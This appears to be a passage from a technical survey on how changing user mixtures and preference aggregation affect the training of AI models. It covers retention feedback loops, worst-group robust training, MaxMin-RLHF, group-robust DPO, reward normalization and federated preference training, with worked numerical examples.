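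Skewness can be low for the whole mixture but very high for a small group within it. Uzbek, Kazakh and Burmese had the largest percentage increases in their share of ChatGPT's users among languages with at least a million active users. If a language grew from 0.01% of users to 0.1%, the skewness of the whole mixture would be only 1.008, but the skewness for that language's speakers alone would be 10,000, because a guarantee for them rests on one training example in every 10,000.

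### What the usage figures leave out

The table gives shares of requests, so one heavy user counts as much as many light ones. OpenAI's *Signals individual data* covers only accounts that individuals manage and excludes enterprise use and Codex, the company's coding agent. Some of the decline in programming may therefore be programmers moving to other products. Users report their own ages, and gender is guessed from first names. The sample also leaves out people who don't let OpenAI train on their data. If these people differ from the rest, the figures describe the available training data better than they do the users, much as data from phones that are charging misrepresents all phones.

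An independent survey shows a similar pattern by age. In Pew Research Center's *Appendix* (2026), the share of Americans aged 65 and over who had ever used ChatGPT rose from 4% in 2023 to 10% in 2025, while the share of those under 30 rose from 33% to 58%. The older group's share was 19% in 2026, after the question was reworded. However, whether someone has ever used a chatbot is a much weaker measure than the number of requests.

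The changes differ between places and products. OpenAI's *From asking to doing* (2026) reports that people aged 35 and over increased their share of messages by more than 10 percentage points in a year in France and Czechia, while their share fell in Singapore. It also describes countries with little ChatGPT use as catching up. For Claude, The Decoder reported that the 20 countries with the highest use per person increased their share of population-adjusted traffic from 45% to 48% between two of Anthropic's reports. A developer can't assume that a user base will become more even as it grows.

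Some changes reverse within days. Anthropic (2026) found in its June Economic Index report that personal use made up about 35% of Claude conversations on weekdays and just under 50% at weekends. On 14 April, the day before the American filing deadline, tax questions were eight times as common as on an average day in May.

### Users who leave because the model serves them badly

So far the mixture has been something that happens to the developer. But a model can also change its own mixture, because people who get bad answers are more likely to stop using it. Hashimoto, Srivastava and colleagues (2018), in *Fairness Without Demographics in Repeated Loss Minimization*, studied a service that retrains its model on its remaining users in every period. If $n_k$ is the number of users in group $k$, $L_k$ the group's expected loss and $b_k$ the number of newcomers per period, then

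$$n_k^{\text{next}} = \nu(L_k)\, n_k + b_k ,$$

where the retention function $\nu$ gives the fraction of users who stay and falls as the loss rises.

Suppose a service has 900 users in one group and 100 in another. Each period, it keeps 90% of the first group and adds 90 new users to it, and keeps 70% of the second and adds 10. The large group stays at 900, while the small one falls to 80, then 66, then 56, and settles where departures equal arrivals, at $10/0.3 \approx 33$ users. The small group's share of all users drops from 10% to about 3.6%, although it still supplies 10% of the newcomers.

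This drop also weakens a mixture set built around current users. With a threefold cap, the set once included mixtures in which the small group had up to a 30% share. The limit is now only 10.7%, at the time the group is doing worst. Centring the set on the mixture of newcomers would avoid this.

Retention is fixed in the example, so the decline stops. In Hashimoto and colleagues' model it can feed on itself, because a smaller group has less influence on the next model. Their simplest case has two groups with equal numbers of newcomers, in which the right answers are $1$ and $-1$. The model is a single number $\theta$ with squared loss, and retention is $e^{-L}$. With equal groups, average-loss training gives $\theta = 0$ and both groups have a loss of 1. Now suppose chance makes group 1 larger than its equilibrium size by a small fraction $\epsilon$ and group 2 smaller by the same fraction:

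1. Training moves the model to $\theta = \epsilon$, which lowers group 1's loss to about $1 - 2\epsilon$.
2. Group 1's retention rises to about $e^{-1}(1 + 2\epsilon)$.
3. The number of its users who stay is therefore about $1 + 3\epsilon$ times the equilibrium number. Since newcomers dilute this lead, the new imbalance is $3\epsilon/e \approx 1.10\,\epsilon$.

The imbalance grows by about 10% per period, and the model ends up serving only one group. Hashimoto and colleagues simulated a classification task with two groups of 1,000, and the model's accuracy was similar and high for both at the start. After 500 rounds, almost no data came from one of the groups.

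Their remedy doesn't require group labels. They minimize the worst loss over a chi-squared ball around the distribution of individual examples, with a radius large enough to include any group above a chosen minimum share $\alpha$. No example can be more than $1/\alpha$ times as likely within such a group as in the whole population, so the group's divergence is at most $1/\alpha - 1$. For a 10% group, a radius of 9 is enough. Hashimoto and colleagues use the square, 81, which is safe but larger than necessary. They acknowledge that data from an attacker can look just like data from a neglected minority.

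In the simulation, robust training kept accuracy at about 80%. Hashimoto and colleagues also tested autocomplete systems for tweets in African-American English and Standard American English. Paid workers each retyped ten tweets using one of ten systems, rated their satisfaction from 1 to 5 and said whether they would keep using it. Robust training raised median satisfaction for the African-American English tweets from 3.7 to 4.0 and retention from 70% to 85%, and slightly lowered both figures for the Standard American English tweets. However, no one left a service in this test. Instead, they put 1,000 survey responses into the equation above. The workers were also assigned to a dialect whether or not they spoke it.

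In the earlier example, raising the small group's retention from 70% to 85% would double its eventual size from 33 to 67 users. A drop in the large group's retention from 90% to 89.6% would cancel this gain, because that group would settle at about 866 users and the total would be no higher than before. At 88%, it would settle at 750. A developer who wants to justify worst-mixture training by its effect on retention therefore has to measure even tiny changes in the majority's retention.

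Retention may also depend on something other than the training loss. A follow-up paper, *Group Retention when Using Machine Learning in Sequential Decision Making* (2019), considers loan applicants, who may stay if they are approved, whether or not the prediction about them was right. People may likewise keep using an assistant because it is free or because their employer chose it.

There is little evidence about people who stop using assistants. OpenAI's usage figures count active users and messages, so a group that tried ChatGPT and gave up would look like a small group. Anthropic (2026) reported in March that experienced Claude users were more likely to get successful responses, and attributed this to habits and strategies those users had developed. The gap could also arise if people who got poor responses tended to leave early.

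### Most assistant training uses pooled data

The federated systems described earlier train keyboards and similar features. Chatterji and colleagues' outline of ChatGPT's training includes no federated step. Developers first train a network to predict the next word in a very large body of text, then train it further on good answers and on scores from other models. Users can opt out of letting OpenAI train on their messages, but those who don't opt out contribute their messages to a central store.

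The worst-mixture objective doesn't depend on where the data are stored. It requires a loss for each group, which is easier to compute on pooled data because the developer can sample any group, redraw the groups later and skip the rounds of communication. DoReMi and group DRO, described earlier, both work on pooled data. Chatterji and colleagues don't mention a worst-mixture objective in their outline, and a changing user base isn't evidence that a company uses one.

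### Protect in advance, estimate the mixture or use the context

A developer facing a changing mixture can protect against a set of mixtures in advance, estimate the current mixture and retrain, or let the model adapt to the user. The earlier coin example allows a direct comparison. One group's label is always 1, the other's is a coin toss, and the developer last measured the coin group at 20% of users. The table gives the overall loss of four models as that share changes:

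| Actual share of the coin group | Trained for 20% | Protected up to 60% | Protected against every mixture | Model sees the group |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 0.325 | 0.441 | 0.693 | 0.139 |
| 40% | 0.545 | 0.526 | 0.693 | 0.277 |
| 60% | 0.765 | 0.611 | 0.693 | 0.416 |
| 100% | 1.204 | 0.780 | 0.693 | 0.693 |

A model protected against coin-group shares of up to 60% does better than one trained for 20% once the coin group exceeds 37% of users. This protection requires labeled groups, data from each group and a defensible limit on the change, but no information about who is using the model today, so it suits changes that are too quick to follow. Developers won't retrain Claude every Friday, but one who knows that personal use moves between 35% and 50% can protect against that range. The skewness is only 1.10 for a model trained on the weekday mixture. Protection fails when new users are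 unlike any training group, and until the expected change happens, the protected model is less accurate than one trained for the current mixture.

Estimating the new mixture works well when the population changes slowly, and a rough estimate can be enough. If the coin group has reached 29%, the model trained for 20% has a loss of 0.424, only 0.010 above the best possible. Full protection would give a loss of 0.693.

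To make the estimate, the developer needs recent traffic and some way of recognising the groups in it. An imperfect classifier will do if its error rates are known. Suppose it correctly flags 90% of group 2's requests but also flags 5% of group 1's. If it flags 22% of the new traffic, then group 2's share is

$$\frac{0.22 - 0.05}{0.90 - 0.05} = 20\%.$$

This assumes that each group still writes as it did before. If the classifier now catches only 70% of group 2's requests, it will flag 18% of the traffic, and the same formula will give 15%.

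When the groups are hard to recognise, the developer can train, say, 20 models for different mixtures and pick the one with the lowest loss on a small sample of new requests with known good answers. If losses lie between 0 and 1, a random sample of 1,000 requests is enough to estimate all 20 average losses to within 0.058 with 95% confidence. Training a new model on those 1,000 requests would be much less reliable.

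Knowing the mixture doesn't provide more data, however. If group 2 has grown from 2% to 20%, each of its old examples now counts ten times as much, and the skewness is still 2.65. New examples from the group would lower it. A developer who retrains on recent traffic gets these automatically, and the training mixture follows the user population with a delay. But this creates the feedback loop that Hashimoto and colleagues studied. A group that leaves also disappears from the next training set, so even an accurate estimate of the current mixture is a poor guide to who would use a better model.

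### When the mixture stops mattering

The last column of the table shows the advantage of telling the groups apart. Suppose the model receives the group $k$ as an input along with the request, and the class of models is rich enough to contain one model, $h^*$, that behaves in the best possible way for every group at once. Then for any model $h$ and any mixture $\lambda$,

$$\sum_k \lambda_k L_k(h) \;\ge\; \sum_k \lambda_k \min_{h'} L_k(h') \;=\; \sum_k \lambda_k L_k(h^*) .$$

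Each group's share of users affects which model is best only when groups need different responses to the same input. Otherwise, the same model is best for every mixture, and the developer doesn't need to guess the shares. The shares still affect the overall loss, because some groups are harder for the model than others.

Assistants often get this information without asking for it. A question in Uzbek shows the user's language, and a request to shorten a business email shows that it is about work. Earlier messages help too. In an invented example from Chatterji and colleagues, the message "10 more" is meaningless on its own but clear after a request for cultural activities to do with teenagers.

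Context that identifies the group only some of the time still reduces the conflict between groups. Suppose it does so in 80% of requests in the coin example, equally often in both groups. The model then has to trade one group off against the other only in the remaining 20%. Worst-mixture training's benefit to the coin group shrinks from 0.144 to 0.029, and its harm to the other group shrinks from 0.405 to 0.081. The break-even share is still 74%, but the choice of training method matters much less to both groups.

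A model that conditions on context still needs enough data from each group, since it can recognise a rare language perfectly and still answer badly in it. Groups may also compete for the model's capacity, or for the time of the people who write and grade its training examples. Context can also be misleading, as when a doctor asks a question in the same words as a worried patient.

Personalization goes further and learns from one user's history. In a standard statistical model, the best weight to give to a user's own average, as against everybody's, is

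$$\frac{n}{n+v},$$

where $n$ is the number of past observations and $v$ is the variance within one person's observations divided by the variance between people. If $v$ is 20, the weight is 20% after 5 observations and 90% after 180. Privacy rules or a user's own choice may keep $n$ at zero.

New users therefore get mostly the shared default. If the retention model is right, they are also the most likely to leave over a few bad answers. A default trained on all messages may not suit them, because established users send more messages. OpenAI found that people sent 50% more messages per day six months after signing up than when they joined. The relevant mixture for the default is the one among people whose requests reveal little about them, and a developer can estimate it separately from the mixture of all users.

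## Preference training for the worst-off group of users

When a request reveals little about the user, an assistant has to give a default answer. The mix of users then matters most where groups disagree about what a good answer is, such as how blunt a reply should be or how to treat a political dispute. Developers settle many of these questions by training on human preferences.

### Pooled comparisons follow the mix of raters

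In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people called raters see two answers to the same prompt and pick the one they prefer. The developer then fits a reward model, which gives each answer $i$ a score $r_i$. The usual method is the Bradley–Terry formula, which the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) gives as

$$P(i \text{ preferred to } j) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-(r_i-r_j)}} .$$

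Raters choose an answer 73% of the time if it leads its rival by 1 point and 95% of the time if it leads by 3. The developer then trains the assistant to raise its expected score, minus a penalty of $\beta$ times its Kullback–Leibler divergence from the starting model $\pi_{\text{ref}}$. The best assistant under this objective gives answer $y$ a probability proportional to $\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)\,e^{r(y)/\beta}$. With $\beta = 0.05$, a lead of only 0.05 points multiplies an answer's odds relative to its rival by 2.7. Errors in combining people's preferences can therefore look minor in the reward model but still greatly affect the assistant, as *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (2026) warns.

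Direct preference optimization (DPO) skips the separate reward model and expresses the score through the assistant's own probabilities, which the developer can fit directly to the comparisons. But according to *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026), DPO has the same aggregation problem, because it also lacks a theory of whose preferences count.

Suppose group $u$ supplies a share $\eta_u$ of the comparisons and prefers answer $i$ to answer $j$ with probability $p_u$. Chakraborty, Qiu and colleagues (2024), in *MaxMin-RLHF*, show that the best-fitting single reward model predicts the weighted average, $\sum_u \eta_u p_u$. If group 1 prefers $i$ 90% of the time and group 2 prefers it 20% of the time, the prediction is 62% when group 1 supplies 60% of the comparisons and 41% when it supplies 30%. The favoured answer switches from $i$ to $j$ even though neither group's preferences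 have changed.

Chakraborty and colleagues measured this effect with raters simulated by GPT-4. When two groups had equally many raters, the reward model predicted the first group's choices with 66.8% accuracy and the second's with 70.4%. When the first group had ten times as many raters as the second, accuracy was 71.6% for the first group and 42.0% for the second, which is below the 50% expected from random guessing.

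### Three answers and two groups

Group 1 values answers A, B and C at 1, 0 and 0.55, and group 2 values them at 0, 1 and 0.55. A and B are each group's favourite, and C is a compromise. The average value of each answer depends on group 1's share of the users:

| Group 1's share | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.55 |
| 56% | 0.56 | 0.44 | 0.55 |
| 60% | 0.60 | 0.40 | 0.55 |
| 70% | 0.70 | 0.30 | 0.55 |

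If group 1 makes up 60% of the users, A is best on average. If its share may lie between 50% and 70%, A's worst-case value is 0.50, so C is best. If the range is 56% to 70%, A's worst-case value is 0.56, so A is best again. Raising the lower end of the range by six points therefore changes what the assistant tells everyone, whether the range expresses doubt about the future users or a range of moral weights.

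Pooled comparisons don't reliably identify even the answer with the highest average value. Suppose the Bradley–Terry scores are ten times the values above, so that raters choose very consistently, and group 1 has a 52% share. C has a higher average value than A, 0.55 against 0.52. But nearly everyone in group 1 prefers A to C, so A wins 51.6% of the comparisons between them, and if raters see every pair equally often, the reward model ranks A first. This ranking is in effect the result of a majority vote, in which group 2's larger loss from A counts for little. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* describes such reward models as hidden social welfare functions.

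### MaxMin-RLHF

Chakraborty and colleagues proposed fitting a separate reward $r_u$ for each group and training one assistant $\pi$ for the group with the lowest expected reward:

$$\max_\pi\; \min_u\; \mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi}\big[r_u(y)\big] - \beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}}).$$

This is worst-mixture training over the whole simplex, with rewards in place of losses. The developer doesn't need to know who belongs to which group, only how many groups to look for and which comparisons came from the same rater:

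1. Assign each rater to the reward model that best predicts that rater's choices.
2. Refit each reward model on its own raters, and repeat both steps until the assignments settle.
3. In each round of training, find the group with the lowest expected reward and update the assistant towards that group's reward.

In a first test with GPT-2, 80% of the preference data favoured film reviews with positive sentiment and 20% favoured short ones. Ordinary RLHF produced positive but wordy reviews, while MaxMin-RLHF produced short, positive ones. These preferences barely conflict, because a review can easily satisfy both.

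The larger test used Tulu2-7B, a model with 7 billion parameters, on three datasets with two groups of simulated raters in each. The table shows how often GPT-4 preferred the trained model's answers to those of the original model, first by the standards of group A and then by those of group B:

| Training | First dataset | Second dataset | Third dataset |
|---|---|---|---|
| One reward, ten A raters per B rater | 55.1% / 45.1% | 54.0% / 46.0% | 56.0% / 45.0% |
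| One reward, equal numbers | 56.0% / 52.0% | 53.7% / 54.0% | 55.9% / 52.6% |
| MaxMin-RLHF | 57.5% / 60.0% | 54.5% / 56.0% | 57.8% / 55.6% |

MaxMin-RLHF raised group B's win rate by an average of 11.8 points over the lopsided single reward. But using equal numbers of raters raised it by 7.5 points on its own, and MaxMin-RLHF also learned its rewards from an even split. The fairer comparison is therefore with the middle row, where the advantage is 4.3 points. The test had only 50 prompts, so each win rate has a standard error of about 7 points. Encouragingly, both groups did better with MaxMin-RLHF than in the middle row on all three datasets. Still, the results date from 2024, the models were far smaller than today's assistants, and the larger test used no human raters.

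The method sorted all the raters correctly after four iterations, but it needs several comparisons from each person. *Distortion of AI Alignment* (2025) points out that clustering is hopeless with as few as one comparison per unlabelled user. If 60% of single comparisons favour A over B, 60% of people may always prefer A, or everyone may prefer A 60% of the time. The data would look the same, but only the first population contains a neglected group. *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* (2026) cites Chidambaram and colleagues, who recommend richer feedback than two-way choices for this reason.

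Chakraborty and colleagues also prove what they call an impossibility result. The gap between an assistant trained on a single reward and one made for a particular group grows as the group's preferences become more distinctive and shrinks as its share of the raters increases. But any single assistant can have such a gap when groups conflict. In the example, even MaxMin-RLHF would choose C, which leaves each group 0.45 short of its favourite answer.

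### Rewards have no common zero

The example assumes that a value of 0.55 means the same in both groups. Comparisons can't establish this, because the Bradley–Terry formula contains only the difference between two scores. Adding a constant to all of a group's scores doesn't change the formula's predictions.

For a fixed mixture, the constant doesn't change which answer is best, because it shifts every answer's average by the same amount. But it can change which answer gives the worst-off group the highest value. If we add 1 to all of group 2's values, they become 1, 2 and 1.55. A is then best, because it gives both groups a value of 1 and every other answer gives the worse-off group less. If we subtract 1 instead, B is best by the same rule. The comparisons are identical for the original values and both shifted versions, but a different answer is best in each case.

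The formula sets the size of the differences by how consistently people choose. If group 1 picks its favourite, A, over group 2's favourite, B, 73% of the time, and group 2 picks B over A 95% of the time, the gap between A and B is 1 point in group 1 and 2.94 in group 2. Scaling up group 2's values to match its larger gap makes B the best answer on average, even with 60% of users in group 1. Group 2 may be more consistent because it cares more, or only because it read the answers more carefully.

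Economists have long had the same difficulty comparing people's welfare. *Interpersonally Comparable Utility* (2026) defines utilities as comparable exactly when they can be expressed in a common unit. But the unit determines each person's utility only up to an added constant, so we can weigh one group's gain against another's loss but can't tell which group is worse off.

### Testing the normalizations

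A developer can impose a common scale by rescaling each group's rewards. To see how much the result depends on the method, add a fourth answer, D, which group 1 values at 0 and group 2 finds so insulting that it values it at −9. Nobody would choose D. If the assistant must always give one fixed answer, the best choices for the worst-off group are:

| Scale for each group | Choice among A, B and C | Choice after adding D |
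|---|---|---|
| Values as given | C | C |
| Worst answer 0, best answer 1 | C | A |
| Mean 0, standard deviation 1 | C | A |
| Shortfall from the group's best answer | C | C |
| Gain over an old assistant that answers A 80% of the time and B 20% | A | A |

Scaling scores from 0 to 1 fails because group 2's strong dislike of D stretches its scale. A, previously group 2's worst answer, now scores 0.9, so group 2 no longer seems badly off when it gets A. Group 2 would have done better by hiding how much it dislikes D. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* mentions such incentives to misreport as a general problem when groups have different preferences.

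Standardizing the rewards fails in the same way. *Personalized Group Relative Policy Optimization for Heterogenous Preference Alignment* (2026) shows that a popular training method that normalizes rewards has a related limitation when users' rewards have different distributions.

Measuring each group's gain over the old assistant favours the group that the old assistant served well. Group 1 starts with an average value of 0.8 and group 2 with 0.2, so group 1 loses 0.25 in a switch to C, while group 2 loses only 0.2 in a switch to A.

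Regret, the shortfall from a group's best answer, passes this test. *A Survey of Direct Preference Optimization* (2025) describes MinMax-DPO, which minimizes the largest regret of any subgroup. Added constants cancel in a regret, but differences in scale do not. An irrelevant answer can also still change the choice. Suppose D is instead worth 1.6 to group 1 and −1 to group 2. C's regret for group 1 rises to 1.05, while A's largest regret is 1, so A replaces C. Regret is the easiest of these methods to defend if the developer compares only answers the assistant could reasonably give.

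### Predicting choices instead of comparing rewards

Another way to avoid comparing reward levels is to ask how well the model predicts each group's choices. Ramesh, Hu and colleagues (2024), in *Group Robust Preference Optimization in Reward-free RLHF*, minimize the largest DPO loss of any group:

$$\min_\pi\; \max_g\; \mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}}(\pi, \mathcal{D}_g),$$

where $\mathcal{D}_g$ contains the comparisons from group $g$. The loss depends only on differences between scores, so an added constant has no effect. The algorithm draws one comparison at a time and updates its group's weight by the Hedge rule, scaling up the loss for groups with little data. It then uses the new weight for a step on the model. For convex losses, which covers training only the last layer of a network, the error falls as $1/\sqrt T$ after $T$ steps.

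Unlike MaxMin-RLHF, this method adds the group's name or description to the prompt, so the assistant can give A to group 1 and B to group 2 without a compromise. Worst-group training then matters only if some groups are harder to learn or have less data. The method also requires knowing the user's group when the assistant is in use.

Ramesh and colleagues first tested the method on 300 synthetic comparisons from two groups. It reduced the worst group's loss more than either ordinary training or weighting groups inversely to their size. Its advantage over inverse-size weighting was smaller when the groups differed only in size.

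They then trained Gemma-2B, with about 2 billion parameters, on opinion surveys from Nigeria, Egypt, India, China and Japan. For each question, they counted the country's most common answer as the winner and another answer, chosen at random, as the loser. They used IPO, a variant of DPO with a squared loss that is less prone to overfitting. Over five runs, the worst-group version had a lower loss in the country where its loss was highest, a higher accuracy in the country where its accuracy was lowest, and smaller gaps between countries. But treating the most common answer as the country's preference ignores disagreement within the country, because an answer with 51% support counts the same as one with 95%.

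Prediction loss has its own bias, because some raters are less predictable than others. Suppose group 1 prefers A to B 90% of the time and group 2 does so 60% of the time. Even a perfect model has a loss of 0.325 on group 1 and 0.673 on group 2. Worst-group training therefore concentrates on group 2, as it did on the coin group in the earlier example, even though group 2 may consist of hurried raters who are happy with the assistant.

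Subtracting each group's lowest possible loss would remove this bias, but the developer would have to estimate that loss. Having the same people judge some pairs twice would help separate carelessness from real disagreement. *Distributionally Robust Listwise Preference Optimization* (2026) deals with the noise itself by training against the worst plausible ranking of a list of answers. This protects against inconsistent raters and near-ties, but not against a change in the mix of groups.

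Ramesh and colleagues acknowledge that the worst-group objective can be too cautious, and suggest mixing it with the average loss. Their mixed objective gives group $g$ the weight $(1-\chi)\mu_g + \chi\alpha_g$, where $\mu_g$ is a fixed weight, the adversary sets $\alpha_g$, and $\chi$ lies between 0 and 1. Each group's share is therefore at least $(1-\chi)\mu_g$. If we apply the mixed objective to the values of A, B and C with fixed weights of 60% and 40%, A is best when $\chi$ is below about 8%, and C is best above that. Ramesh and colleagues leave the choice of $\chi$ to future work.

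A newer method, *TPO* (2026), adds protection within each group by training against an adversary that can also change which prompts the group sends and which answers it prefers. Each change has a set limit, much as the balls limit changes to client data.

### Federated preference training

Federated preference training keeps each group's preference data on its own client. *A Systematic Evaluation of Preference Aggregation in Federated RLHF for Pluralistic Alignment* (Srewa, Zhao and Elmalaki, 2025) tests a version in which the server sends the assistant's answers to the groups. Each group scores the answers with a small local model of its preferences, and the server combines the scores into one reward. The groups don't need to train the assistant.

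The groups were countries in an opinion survey, and the assistant, a Gemma model with about 2 billion parameters, predicted how people in each country would answer. Srewa and colleagues compared four ways of combining the groups' scores: the average, the minimum, the maximum and an adaptive rule that gives more weight to groups with low past scores. For example, if two groups have past scores of 0.7 and 0.8, the rule gives them weights of 73% and 27%.

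They concluded that the adaptive rule was the best overall, but the differences were small and mixed. When training used cosine similarity as the score, all four rules gave the same distance from the survey answers, 0.05 on average and 0.06 for the worst-served country. One likely reason is that the adaptive rule reverts to plain averaging when a fairness index reaches 0.9, and on this measure the index was already 0.97 before preference training. When the assistant ranked the survey answers and training used a score for correct positions, averaging gave the worst-served country its highest score, 0.47, compared with 0.45 for the adaptive rule and 0.44 for the minimum.

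The server took the minimum separately for each question, whereas MaxMin-RLHF takes the group with the lowest average. This difference may explain why the minimum didn't help the worst-served country most. Suppose group 1 scores 0.9 and 0.5 on two questions and group 2 scores 0.5 and 0.9. Each group averages 0.7, but the minimum is 0.5 on both questions. A model that scores 0.6 for both groups on both questions would rank higher under the per-question minimum, although both groups would have a lower average.

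A follow-up paper, *APPA* (Srewa, Zhao and Elmalaki, 2026), raised the fairness threshold to 0.99 so that the adaptive rule stays active longer, and tested the rule on two surveys and three models with 0.6 to 3 billion parameters. The rule improved the worst group's score by up to 28% over averaging. When the models predicted the share of people in each country who gave each answer, the rule had the highest average score and the highest worst-country score for all three models. With Gemma, these scores were 0.861 and 0.843, where 1 is a perfect match.

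The results for American demographic groups were less uniform. For the smallest model, the minimum rule had a higher average than the adaptive rule, 0.823 against 0.780. When Llama-3.2-3B ranked the answers, the minimum rule had the higher worst-group score, 0.294 against 0.285, but the adaptive rule had the higher average, 0.499 against 0.434.

These scores are easier to compare across groups than fitted rewards, because 1 means a perfect match for every group. But they measure how well the assistant imitates a group's survey answers, and people may want something quite different when they ask for help with a letter or a medical question. In both training and testing, the targets were also another model's predictions of the survey answers. The experiments therefore compare the aggregation rules under controlled conditions but do not show which assistant the people in these groups would prefer.

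### Whether the choice of raters matters

*The PRISM Alignment Dataset* (2024) was designed to use ratings from real people to study questions such as whether the choice of raters changes which model comes out best. It covers 1,500 English-speaking participants from many countries, including samples that match the census in Britain and the United States. Every rating is linked to the rater's profile. The participants had no guidelines on what makes an answer good, and the dataset deliberately focuses on value-laden and culturally disputed subjects.

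With such data, a developer can rank the models separately for each group. A model that ranks first in every group also ranks first for every mixture of the groups. Suppose instead that model X gets average ratings of 70 and 50 from two groups, while model Y gets 60 and 58. X is then better on average only if the first group makes up more than about 44% of the users.

If one group rates every model more generously, that threshold stays the same but the worst-group comparison can change. In the ratings above, Y has the higher worst-group rating, 58 against 50. If the second group gave every model 20 more points, X would have the higher one, 70 against 60. Numerical ratings therefore don't solve the problem of the missing zero unless people use the scale in the same way. The participants all spoke English, so their ratings are weak evidence about the preferences of the many assistant users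 who write mainly in other languages.

### Compromises that please nobody

An answer that every group tolerates may be one that nobody wants. For example, someone who asks for a firm recommendation could get a vague list of considerations, because each group would object to the other's recommendation.

The worst-group objective does not always favour a compromise, though. If C were worth only 0.45 to each group, tossing a coin between A and B would be better, since it gives each group an expected value of 0.5. It is hard to learn from comparisons whether C is worth 0.45 or 0.55, because both groups rank it second either way. With the scores at ten times the values, group 1 would prefer A to C 98.9% of the time if C is worth 0.55 and 99.6% of the time if it is worth 0.45, so telling the two cases apart takes a lot of comparisons.

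Another possible reply is to vary the answers. *Beyond RLHF and NLHF* (2025) proposes a method that estimates the distribution of preferences from pairwise comparisons, without group labels, and aligns the assistant's outputs proportionally with that distribution. With 60% of users in group 1, an assistant trained along these lines could answer A 60% of the time and B 40% of the time. Both views would still appear, but many users would get the answer meant for the other group. The average value would be 0.52, lower than for always answering A or always answering C.

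If the assistant can guess reasonably well which group a user is in, it can do better than either a compromise or a lottery. Suppose it gives A to people it thinks are in group 1 and B to everyone else, and its guesses are equally accurate for both groups. A correct guess is worth 1 and a wrong one 0, so each group's expected value equals the share of correct guesses. The assistant needs to be right 55% of the time to match the compromise. Where the groups want very different things, it could also ask the user.
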